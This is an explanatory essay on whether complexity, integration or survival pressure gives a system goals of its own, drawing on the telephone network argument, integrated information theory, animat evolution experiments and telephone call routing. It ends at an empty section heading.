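# Complexity, Goals and Survival: What Makes a System Choose for Itself

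## The telephone network argument and the three claims inside it

Agency is the capacity to act on goals of one's own rather than merely carry out a process. A cat that leaves a warm chair to look for food has agency, but a washing machine doesn't, however many programmes it can run. People disagree about what makes the difference. One tempting answer is complexity, the idea that a system with enough parts, connected densely enough, will start to act for itself. The computer designer Hillis (1988) called it a "seductive idea" that a large enough network of artificial neurons would spontaneously begin to think, and Arthur C. Clarke had already published a story in which the telephone system wakes up.

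The telephone network argument is a reply to the idea that complexity gives a system agency, or a will of its own. A telephone switching network is huge and densely connected, and it constantly selects which lines and paths to use and which calls get through. Yet nobody believes that it does any of this for its own sake, or expects that adding a million subscribers would change that. It has no capacity for selfish choice, so complexity cannot be what gives a system agency. The usual explanation is that the network lacks goals of its own, and that only things with a history of struggling to survive have such goals.

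That short chain of reasoning holds three claims:

1. Complexity is not enough for agency.
2. What is missing is independent goals.
3. Independent goals arise only under survival pressure.

Accepting the claim about complexity doesn't commit anyone to the claim about evolution. It is easy to move from the first claim to the last without further argument because the telephone network fits all three equally well.

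### What a switching network is

No company could run a wire from every telephone to every other. A thousand subscribers would need 499,500 wires (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), and a million would need about 500 billion. Instead, each telephone has one line to a nearby exchange, a building full of switching equipment, and the exchanges are connected by trunk lines that different callers use at different times. When someone dials, the digits reach the exchange as signals. The equipment identifies which exchange serves the number, searches for a free path of trunks to it, and holds that path until the call ends, when the trunks become available for other calls. If there is no free path, the caller hears a tone and has to try again. Engineers write the rules the equipment uses to select a path.

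A telephone network suits this argument because the decisions are made inside it and because it is very large. In a talk to network operators, Bush (2002) contrasted the "stupid edge devices" of the traditional voice network, the telephones, with its "very smart core". In the Internet, by his account, the core just forwards packets of data, and the computers at the edge do the clever work. *A Functional Complexity Framework for the Analysis of Telecommunication Networks* (2016) ranks telecommunications networks among the largest things humanity has ever tried to build, and describes them as a mix of sections that differ in age and develop separately.

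### Complexity, choice and goals

A system's complexity depends on how many parts it has and how intricately they affect one another. Rush-hour traffic is complex because thousands of cars brake in response to one another. Traffic has no purpose, so calling a system complex doesn't tell us whether it is for anything.

Integration is a narrower concept. It is the extent to which a system's parts constrain one another, so that the whole can't be described as a set of separate pieces. A warehouse with a thousand ticking clocks has many parts but almost no integration, since removing half of them wouldn't affect the rest. A hanging mobile has perhaps a dozen parts, but touching one moves them all. The telephone network falls somewhere between the two, because each household has its own line but shares the trunks, and a rush of calls in one city can block callers in another. Some theorists think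 integration matters more than size. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), which examines simulated creatures, argues that a system needs an integrated structure of causes and effects to be an autonomous entity from its own point of view, and that processing information alone is not enough.

To choose is to pick one of several available options by some rule or process, whether or not anything is at stake for the chooser. A lift controller chooses when it sends the nearest car. In *Ethics for Machines*, a 2006 lecture, Hall gives a simple model of how a machine chooses. Its world model predicts what would follow from each possible action, its utility function scores each predicted result as better or worse, and the machine performs the action with the highest score. Hall observes that such a machine can improve its world model, because it can check its predictions against events. It has no comparable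 way to improve its utility function, because that function is its only standard for "better".

This sets a very low bar for choice, and the bar for goals is nearly as low. A goal is a state that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or keep, across varied circumstances. In winter, a thermostat runs the heating for longer when a window is open than when it is closed, keeping the room at about 20 degrees either way. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show when talk of goals becomes useful. Describing a falling stone as "wanting to reach the ground" is useless, because it doesn't explain the curve of the stone's path, which Newton's physics predicts directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board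 game go at a high level, the mechanical description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) uses a similarly relaxed test, whether it is useful to describe a thing as pursuing a goal, and accepts that this leaves no threshold at which a robot becomes an agent.

By that standard, the telephone network also has a goal, because it connects calls and reroutes them when a trunk fails. So the explanation must be that the network has no goals of its own, rather than no goals at all.

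A taxi ride can illustrate three kinds of goal, as well as selfish choice. Reaching the passenger's address is an assigned goal for the driver, because someone else sets the standard of success. Getting home by six is an independent goal, because the driver sets that standard. Stopping for petrol is an instrumental goal, which the driver pursues only because it helps to achieve another. Taking a longer route to increase the fare is a selfish choice, because it favours the chooser's own continuation or gain over the interests of others where the two conflict.

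The driver clearly has independent goals, but theorists disagree about what it would take for anything else to have them. A goal can surprise a system's designers without being independent. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats artefacts as things whose ends come from outside, and argues that a complex artefact will still acquire instrumental goals that no designer foresaw, through chance interactions among its many parts and its surroundings. Such a goal may still serve only an end that somebody assigned.

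A more elaborate goal also doesn't bring a system closer to owning it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades goals on a separate scale, from no goal (in which case the system is not an agent) to goals that require a system to balance and sequence many difficult subgoals. That scale measures how complex a goal is but doesn't establish whose goal it is.

### Three meanings of "selfish"

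"Selfish" has at least three meanings, and an argument about selfish machines can change from one to another without anyone noticing.

In ordinary speech, "selfish" describes a motive. A man who takes the bigger slice because he wants it, believing that his sister wants it too, is selfish even if she turns out not to be hungry. The word can also describe a pattern of behaviour without implying any motive. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and gets all the food. We can call this selfish because it benefits the chick at the others' expense, without assuming that a blind, day-old bird has a motive.

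Biologists use "selfish" in yet another way, to describe genes. A gene is selfish if its effects tend to increase the number of its own copies, though genes have no motives. Selfish genes can easily produce unselfish animals. Stinging a mammal usually kills a worker honeybee, but the habit persists because the colony she defends is full of close relatives who carry the same genes. Hall (2000), in an earlier essay also called *Ethics for Machines*, makes the general point that altruism towards relatives can arise simply because selection acts on genes rather than individuals. It therefore takes a good deal more argument to get from "evolution favours selfish genes" to "evolved creatures are selfish".

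The telephone argument is about selfish choice in the behavioural sense, which an observer can check. In this sense, a machine could in principle make selfish choices without having anything that deserves to be called a motive.

### A history, a present condition, and a feeling

Survival pressure is a history in which variants that kept themselves going and copied themselves replaced those that did not. Bacteria in a hospital have such a history because only those that survived antibiotics left descendants. Precariousness is a present condition in which a system will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps it going, like a swimmer treading water far from shore.

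Precariousness and a history of natural selection nearly always occur together in living things, and writers tend to mention them together. Christian (2015), in *Is Anyone In Charge Of This Thing?*, begins with precariousness: organisms live in unstable surroundings, so they have to adjust constantly, and this makes them seem to have purposes and make choices. He then adds that, because of natural selection, most organisms, most of the time, choose the options that help them survive and reproduce. These are separate explanations, and one can apply without the other. A candle flame is precarious, because it lasts only as long as its own heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it has no line of competing ancestors. Nobody takes a flame for an agent, which suggests that precariousness is not enough by itself. A wild grass seed in a seed bank's freezer has millions of years of survival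 pressure behind it, but at present it does almost nothing to stay in existence, because the freezer preserves it.

A history of selection does not always amount to survival pressure. Telephone equipment has competed in a market for more than a century, and designs that sold badly disappeared, but people chose among the designs for their own purposes. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, argues that when designers with foresight choose which machines continue, they may well choose docile and obedient ones, so even ruthless commercial competition need not favour selfish traits.

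Consciousness is different from agency. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* uses a working definition in which a thing is conscious if it "feels like" something to be that thing, whereas agency concerns what a system does and for whose ends. A system could have one without the other. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Slate interviewed, thinks it might already feel like something to be the Internet, based on a rough estimate of its size. He also thinks the Internet may have none of our survival instincts, because it did not evolve among predators and rivals. It would then be conscious but have little or no agency. A roundworm moving up a chemical gradient could be an example of the opposite. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* counts this as purposeful behaviour and defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, without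 mentioning feeling.

Some writers include consciousness in their definition of agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) requires an agent to have its own intention, an inner representation of the situation and "a moment of conscious decision", among other things. This rules out unconscious agents purely by definition. The telephone argument does not depend on such a strong definition. The network is not an agent because it pursues nothing on its own account, and this would be true whether or not it was conscious.

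### Where the claims come apart

A single vastly complex system without agency is enough to show that complexity does not guarantee agency. The telephone network is one example. A hurricane is another, since it has countless interacting parcels of air but no stake in where it makes landfall. Complexity might still be necessary for agency, and a different arrangement of equally many parts might have agency, as a brain evidently does.

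The claim about missing goals is harder to assess, partly because half of it is true by definition. If agency is the capacity to act on one's own goals, a system without any is not an agent. The other half is the diagnosis that the network falls short of agency because it lacks its own goals, rather than something else. One example is weak evidence for this, because the network differs from a cat in too many other ways. It is less tightly integrated, and survival pressure did not shape it. It is also not precarious, since an exchange would remain intact if nobody called, and technicians and a power company look after it. Someone could accept the claim about complexity but argue that the more basic lack is integration, and that a network would come to have purposes if its parts constrained one another as closely as those of a brain.

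The boldest published arguments concern survival pressure. Several appeared in 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, the social psychologist Baumeister (2015) made an argument close to the telephone one. He held that living things care what happens because life mostly seeks to sustain life, while a computer, neither alive nor a product of evolution, cares about nothing. There is "no 'I' in the computer", he wrote, because it does not begin with wanting the things that would keep it going. Baumeister was discussing thinking rather than complexity, so if he is right, even intelligence is not enough, which is a stronger conclusion than the telephone example can support. Raza (2015), in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, went further and explicitly argued that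 only a fully Darwinian process, with reproduction, variation and natural selection, could give a creature desires of its own. In his view, even a machine that copied the working structure of the human brain would fall short, because its needs would differ from ours and its makers would end up choosing its values.

Someone could agree that no amount of switching equipment will ever want anything, yet think that an engineer could supply what is missing. The neuroscientist Knutson (2015), in *The Robot With A Hidden Agenda*, comes close to this position. He doubts that absorbing more information would make a machine an agent, or that self-awareness is necessary. He thinks self-interest might turn an automaton into an agent, and proposes giving a robot the goals of surviving and procreating, letting it learn what promotes them, and having it act continually on what it learns. The robot would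 need no ancestors. The evolutionary biologist Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, regards self-interest as foreign to machines, but allows that they might become self-interested if they had to compete for electricity or petrol to survive and could alter their own behaviour. On one reading, this route combines precariousness with learning, and it could happen within the working life of a single machine.

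Raza can give Knutson the obvious answer that an engineer assigned the robot's goals. But a cat did not choose its hunger either, and it seems odd to conclude that the hunger is not its own. If a laboratory built an exact duplicate of a living mouse, molecule by molecule, the copy would run for cheese just as fast as the original, despite having no parents and no history. Anyone who thinks the copy wants the cheese on its own account has given up the claim that every creature with goals of its own must itself have come through survival pressure. A defender of that claim can still reply that the laboratory copied a pattern only evolution could have produced, so the copy's goals still depend on evolutionary history. That is a weaker claim, about where such patterns first come from. The known cases cannot settle it because, as The Transmitter notes, animals are the only successful autonomous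 agents we know of, and all of them evolved.

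## Why people expected complexity to produce a will

The best argument for the complexity view starts from the brain. A nerve cell receives signals from its neighbours and sends one on if enough of them arrive. It seems to want nothing, like a relay in a telephone exchange (though the philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested that neurons may be selfish in a small way). Yet about 100 billion nerve cells together produce a person who wants things, and nobody has found an extra ingredient that enters between one cell and 100 billion. It seems to follow that wanting comes from having enough simple parts with the right connections, and that a machine with enough relays could want things too.

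Supporters of this view, though, often went on to describe something other than wanting, such as a flood of ideas, unpredictable behaviour or consciousness.

### The atomic pile

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave a version of this idea in his reply to Ada Lovelace, who had objected a century earlier that a calculating machine can only do what we tell it to do. He granted that a machine's response to an idea can soon die away, like the note of a struck piano string. But he also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that fades, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and might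 turn a single idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

Simple arithmetic shows why a threshold is reasonable to expect. Suppose each idea prompts *k* further ideas on average. If *k* is 0.9, one idea leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 ideas. If *k* is 0.99, the total is 100. But if *k* is 1.1, the total has no limit, and the fiftieth round of prompted ideas alone contains about 117. A small increase in *k*, from just below 1 to just above it, is therefore enough to keep the process from stopping.

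This is a problem for the telephone network argument. Someone who had only studied small piles might conclude that every pile eventually goes quiet. Similarly, the fact that no telephone network has shown a will wouldn't prove that a larger one never could.

However, size matters in a uranium pile because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. A pile of lead bricks can't sustain a chain reaction at any size. The analogy shows that thresholds exist, but not whether switching equipment is more like uranium or lead, and adding more equipment is a poor way to find out.

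Turing's threshold also concerns ideas rather than a will. He thought animal minds were "very definitely subcritical". A cat would then be well below the threshold, but it still wants food, so crossing the threshold can't be what gives a creature goals. Turing never claimed that it was, and he admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument, calling it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". He also thought that getting a machine to pass as human in a typed conversation was mainly a problem of programming rather than size, and he would have been surprised if it needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes.

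In a 1961 paper arguing that minds are not machines, the philosopher J. R. Lucas discussed the atomic pile and agreed that complexity often introduces differences in kind. Although it sounded implausible to him, he allowed that a complicated enough machine might become unpredictable even in principle and start to have "a mind of its own". It would have to do things that nobody had programmed into it and that we recognised as intelligent, rather than as mistakes or random shots. Lucas imagined making such a mind out of valves and relays, the components of the electronics and telephone exchanges of his day, and described this as a second way of bringing minds into the world, alongside having children.

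Lucas conceded less than he seemed to. He held that such a thing would no longer count as a machine, because nobody could understand the whole from the operation of its parts. By that definition, no machine could ever have a mind of its own. The phrase "a mind of its own" is also ambiguous, because people use it for things that they don't believe have preferences. When they say it about a supermarket trolley, they mean that it doesn't go where they push it.

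### Losing track of the causes

A more recent proposal uses unpredictability as a test for agency. Wyard, in *Machines and Beings*, defines a machine as a system whose behaviour we can trace to causes outside it, such as its programmers and operators. He suggests that we have found agency when "causal chains disappear (for all practical purposes) inside complex objects". Complexity alone isn't enough, since we can still trace the effects of many complex biological systems to external causes. The chain disappears only when an object has so many parts and so much internal freedom that our instruments can't follow the chain through it. His main example is the human brain and body.

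This fits the way people usually explain things. We explain a door's opening by whatever moved it, such as the wind, but if a woman opened it because she wanted some air, we normally don't look for a cause beyond her.

Wyard himself raises the objection that the test may only measure our ignorance. If scientists came to understand the brain's lower-level parts, they might trace the causes straight through it, and human agency might turn out to be an illusion. He doubts this will happen, partly because he doesn't know what to make of a world without agents.

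The objection seems stronger than he allows, because it is very easy to build something whose causes are hard to follow. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. An outsider could not trace the causes of a reply, but Turing had the program and could work through it. It would be strange if that difference made the machine an agent to outsiders but not to him.

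Wyard could answer that an engineer could open the computer and follow every step, whereas nobody can yet do this with a brain, but this makes agency depend on the best available instruments. If a laboratory mapped every connection in a cat's brain and learned to predict each movement, the cat would lose its agency under this test, even though it would still pursue the same goals in the same way.

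### Clarke's telephones and Koch's transistors

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network becomes ever more interconnected until it starts to act like a newborn baby, and it causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Sources give different dates for the story. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* gives 1961 but names no magazine. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Internet* entry places it in *Playboy* but gives both January 1965 and January 1964, and a separate passage in the encyclopedia on Clarke's work for the magazine also gives January 1964. The mid-1960s is therefore the safest date, and 1961 looks like a mistake.

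The encyclopedia groups Clarke's story with others that rest on a "vague sense" that enough connectivity could spontaneously produce a hostile machine mind. Even if the network woke up, it would need some reason to be hostile and to want control of the banks. Human babies are born hungry and protest when nobody feeds them, so comparing the network to a baby makes it easy to overlook that nobody had built hunger into the exchanges.

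Tim Berners-Lee has said that the story helped inspire his idea for the World Wide Web. In 2012, Slate asked whether the resulting network could wake up. The neuroscientist Christof Koch responded by multiplying the several billion computers in the world by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each, which gives roughly 10^18 transistors. That is about a thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain, the junctions through which nerve cells influence one another, which number about 10^15.

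Koch said that a system needs the right kind of connections as well as many parts, and he acknowledged that the Internet's architecture is very different from the brain's. If the number of parts were enough, the Internet would have passed the brain's level long before anyone asked the question. But his total doesn't reflect how the transistors are connected, so a warehouse of 10^18 unwired transistors would give the same result. A transistor is also a poor match for a synapse, since a transistor in a computer chip is a simple switch, while a synapse can become stronger or weaker with use.

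Koch, one of the scientists most willing to credit the Internet with an inner life, also compared it to a newborn, but a much less alarming one than Clarke's. It would be "utterly naive to the world", with perhaps none of our survival instincts. Robert J. Sawyer, who has written a trilogy of novels in which the Web becomes conscious, told Slate that a conscious Internet would be the only one of its kind, with no rivals or companions. It would have every reason to expect to exist for as long as the planet, so consciousness would not automatically bring a fear of death.

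Koch suggested that a conscious Internet might experience a large power failure as something like pain. If it did, something would matter to it, and this would bring it much closer to having a goal than any number of transistors could. But nothing in the calculation implies that losing power would hurt rather than be pleasant or make no difference.

### Three replies to Koch

Dennett agreed with Koch that the Internet had the right kind of material and connectivity to be the physical basis for a "planetary mind", but thought it "unlikely in the extreme" that it would be conscious. He argued that the connections in a brain are deeply organised to serve particular purposes, and that even human and chimpanzee brains differ in their architecture. A network that people designed for entirely different purposes would be very unlikely to have the right features by chance. The physicist Sean Carroll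 argued similarly that the Internet could have as much computing capacity as a brain, but that brains are the product of millions of generations of natural selection. He saw nothing comparable that would make the Internet conscious.

Both replies give good reasons to doubt that a network carrying email would develop the brain's organisation by accident. But they don't rule out someone copying that organisation deliberately, and they don't show that natural selection is the only process that could produce it.

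The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked on Science 2.0 why ecosystems aren't conscious if complexity is all it takes. He also complained that people who say a conscious Internet is possible "in principle" can rarely name the principle, and seem to mean only that they can't think of a reason why not. He criticised Dennett for calling the Internet the right kind of stuff without explaining what makes it the right kind. Pigliucci suspects that the material matters. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a computer that simulates every reaction in photosynthesis without producing any sugar.

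A rainforest counts against the complexity view of agency, as do a hurricane and the telephone network. Koch could fairly reply that a forest has the wrong kind of connections, but he would then have to explain which kind is right.

### Phi, a measure of integration

Koch's preferred answer comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Tononi proposed a quantity called phi to measure how integrated a system is. According to the theory, the higher a system's phi, the more conscious it is. Although this is not a theory of agency, a system presumably has to be a single thing to have a goal of its own, and phi is an attempt to distinguish a single thing from a collection of parts.

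The brain provides some of the best evidence that how a system's parts are arranged matters more than how many it has. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, has about 69 billion nerve cells, roughly four times as many as the cerebral cortex, which has about 16 billion. Yet Tononi points out that removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, whereas removing the cortex eliminates it. He attributes this to the lack of sideways connections between the cerebellum's basic modules.

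Phi is easiest to understand in a very small system, such as two lamps that update at every tick of a clock. If each lamp repeats its own previous state, separating them would change nothing, so phi is zero. If each lamp instead copies the other's previous state, setting the left lamp at random makes the right lamp's next state random too. The left lamp therefore has one bit of influence on the right, which is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. The right lamp has the same influence on the left, so phi is 2 bits.

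Adding a second pair of lamps that copy each other, with no connection to the first pair, doubles the number of parts. But a cut between the pairs loses nothing, so phi for all four lamps together is zero. It would still be zero for a million separate pairs.

Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, sets out the general procedure, using an early version of the definition:

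1. Divide the system into two groups of parts, A and B.
2. Hold B in its current state, set A at random, and measure how much B's next state varies.
3. Do the same in the other direction, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one with the least influence across it, allowing for the fact that a very small group can't carry much. Phi is the influence across that weakest division.

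The number of divisions grows very quickly with the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has more than 10^29 divisions, so nobody could redo Koch's calculation for the Internet by checking them all.

### Aaronson's grid

Aaronson, a computer scientist, objects that very simple systems can have an enormous phi, though he doesn't dispute that phi measures something. One of his examples is a system that treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's value at a series of points, so that every output depends on every input. CD and DVD players use codes of this kind to recover data from damaged discs. Aaronson calculates that with around 10^14 numbers, such a system would have a higher phi than any plausible estimate for the human brain, even though it only multiplies and adds.

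He also found that the definition gave no single value of phi for his original example. To get one, he had to repeat half of the rows in the calculation, even though this made the system less integrated in any intuitive sense. Phi then equaled half of the system's total information content.

Tononi wrote a fourteen-page reply. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the result and offered an even simpler case, agreeing that a large flat grid of XOR gates is conscious according to his theory. An XOR gate is a circuit element that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Aaronson adds that phi for a square grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would have a phi of around 1,000. If the same gates were arranged in a single line, phi would stay tiny however long the line was.

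Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. He thought a theory of consciousness should be judged by how well it explains established facts about the brain, such as those about the cerebellum. Aaronson replied that we would throw away a new thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice, because "hotter" means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He also thought Tononi was applying two standards. If we can't rely on common sense to tell us that a grid isn't conscious, it is unclear how we know that the cerebellum isn't. It might have a separate consciousness that the rest of the brain has no access to.

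Aaronson seems right about the double standard, but the question of agency doesn't depend on which of them is right. High integration isn't enough to give a system a goal of its own. Even if it feels like something to be the grid, as Tononi holds, the grid doesn't bring about or maintain any particular state across varied circumstances, so it lacks a goal even in the weak sense in which a thermostat has one. The disc player does have a goal, recovering the recording, but an engineer assigned it.

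George Reeke, Gerald Edelman and colleagues had already objected in 2006 to reducing consciousness to one number. Reeke compared it to judging an economy by its gross domestic product, which may show the economy's size but leaves out a vast number of details, according to Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*. He recommended looking at development and learning as well as a network's fixed properties. In his view, nobody programs a brain, and it has to interact with the world to work out for itself what its signals mean.

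### The animats

Integration might still be necessary for agency, even if it isn't sufficient. One way to investigate this is to find systems that behave equally well but differ in how integrated they are. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) used simulated evolution to produce such systems in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*.

Their animats were simulated creatures in a simple video game, set in a world 16 units wide and 36 units high. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and a block that left one side of the screen reappeared on the other. The animat sat at the bottom, was three units wide, and could move left or right. It had two sensors that looked straight up, with a blind spot between them, two motors, and up to four hidden elements connecting them. Every element was either on or off. In the simplest task, the animat had to catch blocks one unit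 wide and avoid blocks three units wide. It could sometimes tell a block's size from a single sensor reading, because only a wide block could trigger both sensors at once. But to tell which way the block was drifting, it had to combine readings from different moments, which required some memory.

Each run began with 100 animats that had no connections between their elements. The program tested every animat on 128 falling blocks, gave the higher scorers a better chance of being copied, and randomly mutated the genes that determined the copies' wiring. It repeated this for 60,000 generations. Each task had 50 independent runs.

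On the simplest task, the average final score was about 94 per cent, and 13 of the 50 runs produced animats that never made a mistake. Six of the 13 had integrated brains, with hidden elements that influenced each other. The other seven had a phi of zero. Each of their hidden elements could remember its own previous state, like the lamps that copied themselves, but the elements did not influence one another. Nobody could have told from the scores which of the 13 were integrated. In one run, the animats evolved some integration early on, and their score jumped when they later lost it.

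Harder tasks changed the balance:

| Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Average final score | Runs with a perfect final score | Best score with phi at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 of 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 of 50 | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | none | 96.1% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | none | 89.8% |

On the second task, 16 of the 22 perfect runs ended with integrated brains. On the hardest task, which required the most memory, all eight runs that scored above 90 per cent ended with integrated brains. The best animat on that task correctly caught or avoided 125 of the 128 blocks. Disabling one sensor on the simplest task, which made the animats rely more on memory, also increased integration.

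These results support the modest claim that a small system can do more if its elements influence each other. The animats had only four hidden elements. Albantakis and colleagues note that a system with a phi of zero could in principle solve any of these tasks if it had enough parts and enough time. Evolution may therefore favour integrated brains because extra parts use up resources. That is a good reason to expect animals to have integrated brains, but it doesn't follow that integration gives a system a will.

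Albantakis returned to the experiment in *A Tale of Two Animats* and asked whether the animats had goals. The sentence "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes a perfect animat's behaviour completely, but it comes from the experimenter, who used that rule to select the animats. Albantakis argues that a goal can matter to the animat itself only if something in the animat's own mechanism makes it matter. The integrated brain she examines has two hidden elements, which can draw at most three distinctions. She thinks these could at best amount to something like "same" and "different", which is too little to include the idea of a block, let alone a desire to catch one. In her view, the unintegrated animats are even further from having goals, because they are cascades of switches with no unified system that could have them.

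She concludes that we can't infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed, and that the animats are still far from having intrinsic goals. She thinks such goals would require an integrated system with an enormous number of mechanisms, but leaves open what kind of structure it would need.

Albantakis's claim that integration is necessary comes from the theory, not the experiment, in which animats without integration did just as well on the simplest task. The claim about an enormous number of mechanisms makes complexity a requirement again. It may be right, but animats with eight elements can't test it. The animats had also gone through 60,000 generations of selection. If Albantakis is right about them, selection and integration together don't guarantee that a system has its own goals, at least when an experimenter decides what to select for.

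If someone reversed the scoring for one of the perfect animats, so that it earned points for catching large blocks and avoiding small ones, its wiring and phi would stay the same, but it would get every block wrong. Transistor counts and phi describe a system's structure, and neither the number of parts nor how they influence one another determines which scoring is right. To get from structure to a goal of the system's own, we need a further premise about what makes one outcome better than another for the system itself, such as the idea, in accounts based on living organisms, that success means staying in existence.

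## How a telephone network chooses a route, and for whom

Engineers decide what counts as success for a telephone network before they build it. In a handbook for such engineers, Iversen (2015) describes their task as designing the cheapest system that gives a "predefined grade of service". For telephone calls, this is mainly a limit on the share of callers who can't get through at the busiest time of day. The network then makes an enormous number of choices that help keep it within that limit.

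### One call through a fixed hierarchy

Iversen uses an older type of exchange to explain how a call is connected, since modern exchanges do the same job in software. Suppose a woman in a village phones her brother in a city. Lifting the handset closes an electrical circuit, and a relay at her local exchange identifies her line. The exchange selects an idle "cord", a circuit named after the cables that operators once plugged in. It connects the cord to an idle register, which sends her the dial tone and stores the digits she dials. A processor then works out from the number which exchange serves her brother.

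Most national networks are hierarchies, with local exchanges at the bottom and, above them, exchanges that connect other exchanges. If her exchange has a direct link to her brother's, the equipment looks for a free circuit on it. If there is no such link, it passes the call and the digits to a higher exchange, which has links to more places. Under fixed routing, engineers decide in advance which routes an exchange may use and in what order. If every permitted circuit is busy, she hears a busy tone, and staying on the line won't get her through.

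Some of the rules protect the exchange's own equipment. They could pass for self-care, but engineers wrote them because worn or blocked equipment loses calls. The exchange uses its cords and registers in rotation, which spreads the wear evenly and helps callers too, since someone who gets a faulty cord and tries again will seldom get the same one. It also disconnects any call that occupies a register too long, so that one caller can't block a vital part of the exchange.

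### How many callers get a busy tone

The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out in 1917 how many callers a group of circuits will turn away, as Gibbens and Turner (1997) explain in *Call routing in telephone networks*. His formula, known as Erlang B, needs only two numbers. One is *C*, the number of circuits. The other is *v*, the average number of calls that would be in progress if nobody were turned away, which engineers measure in units called erlangs. For example, 160 three-minute calls an hour amount to 8 erlangs, because 160 × 3 ÷ 60 = 8. The share of calls that the group loses is:

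E(*v*, *C*) = (*v*^*C* / *C*!) ÷ (1 + *v* + *v*²/2! + … + *v*^*C*/*C*!)

The terms in the second bracket give the relative likelihood of finding no circuits, one circuit, two circuits and so on in use. The first bracket is the term for all the circuits being in use. With 8 erlangs and 10 circuits, the first bracket is about 295.9 and the second about 2,432.1, so the group loses 12.2 per cent of its calls. *How much blocking?*, a worked example for an online Erlang calculator, gives the same figure.

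One call in eight is lost, even with two more circuits than the average demand, because people phone at random moments and their calls sometimes bunch together. The formula also assumes that anyone who gets a busy tone gives up, but real callers often redial and make the congestion worse.

If the traffic and the number of circuits both double, to 16 erlangs and 20 circuits, the loss falls to about 6.4 per cent, because random bunching of calls matters less in a larger group. A bigger network can therefore do its job better, but engineers still decide what that job is.

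### Dynamic Alternative Routing

Fixed routes work badly when the traffic isn't what the engineers expected. A television vote can overload one city, or a digger can cut a cable, while circuits elsewhere stand idle. Dynamic routing schemes look for these spare circuits. In a scheme that Bell Northern Research developed, a central processor collected the state of the network's trunks every ten seconds, according to *A Taxonomy of Rerouting in Circuited Switched Networks*. British Telecom and a group of Cambridge mathematicians developed a much simpler scheme that needs no central controller.

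Gibbens, Kelly and Key (1988) describe the method in *Dynamic Alternative Routing*. For each destination, an exchange stores the name of one intermediate exchange to use when the direct link is full. It handles each call as follows:

1. Use the direct link if it has a free circuit.
2. If it doesn't, try the two-link path through the stored intermediate exchange.
3. If that path has room, connect the call and keep the same intermediate exchange for next time.
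4. If that path is full too, refuse the call, and draw a new intermediate exchange at random for the next call that needs one.

In 1989, the top tier of the British network had some 53 exchanges, each linked to every other, according to *Trunk reservation with automatic alternative routing* (Ingham and Elvidge, 1989). Each pair of exchanges therefore had 51 possible detours through a third. The method stores only one of these detours at a time and keeps no record of how the others performed.

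The exchange still finds the better detours. Suppose there are only two, and one turns away 10 per cent of its calls while the other turns away 50 per cent. The exchange stays with a detour until a call fails, which takes 10 calls on average on the better one and 2 on the worse one. On average, then, 10 out of every 12 calls take the better detour, and 2 of the 12 fail, or 17 per cent. If the exchange picked a detour at random for each call, 30 per cent would fail.

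Gibbens and colleagues built a mathematical model on this reasoning and compared it with simulations. In a network of 5 exchanges, the model's predicted loss for every stream of traffic fell within the simulation's 95 per cent confidence limits. In a network of 14, the model and simulation agreed well even when the network was losing only 0.03 per cent of its calls. These comparisons show only that the model is accurate. A better test of the routing method used a model of the network that carried international calls through London. The researchers searched for the best way to divide traffic among the routes for each traffic pattern. Dynamic Alternative Routing with a fixed first choice did just as well without any such search.

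Gibbens and Turner say that mathematicians have proved an upper limit on how well any routing scheme can perform, and that this one comes close to it. British Telecom introduced the method in its trunk network at the end of March 1996, according to the Cambridge Statistical Laboratory's *Dynamic Alternative Routing* page. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, also found dynamic routing worthwhile. *Servicing and Real-Time Control of Networks With Dynamic Routing* gives the saving in reserve capacity as about 5 per cent of the network's first cost.

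### Refusing calls that would fit

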